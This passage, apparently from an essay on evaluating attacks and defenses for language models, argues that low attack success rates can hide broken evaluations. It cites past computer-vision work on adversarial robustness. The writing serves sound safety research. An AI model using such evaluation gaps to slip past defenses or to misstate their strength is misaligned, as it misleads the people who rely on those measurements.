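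The comparison with image generation is least convincing for defenses. People can see whether generated images have improved, even if the official metric is poor. A low attack success rate on a defended model may mean that the defense works, or that a misplaced target or missing system message made the attack fail, and the researcher sees mostly refusals either way. Beyer and colleagues offer a closer precedent from computer vision, where researchers spent a decade trying to protect image classifiers from adversarial inputs. The problem remains largely unsolved, which they attribute partly to faulty evaluations that obscured which defenses worked.
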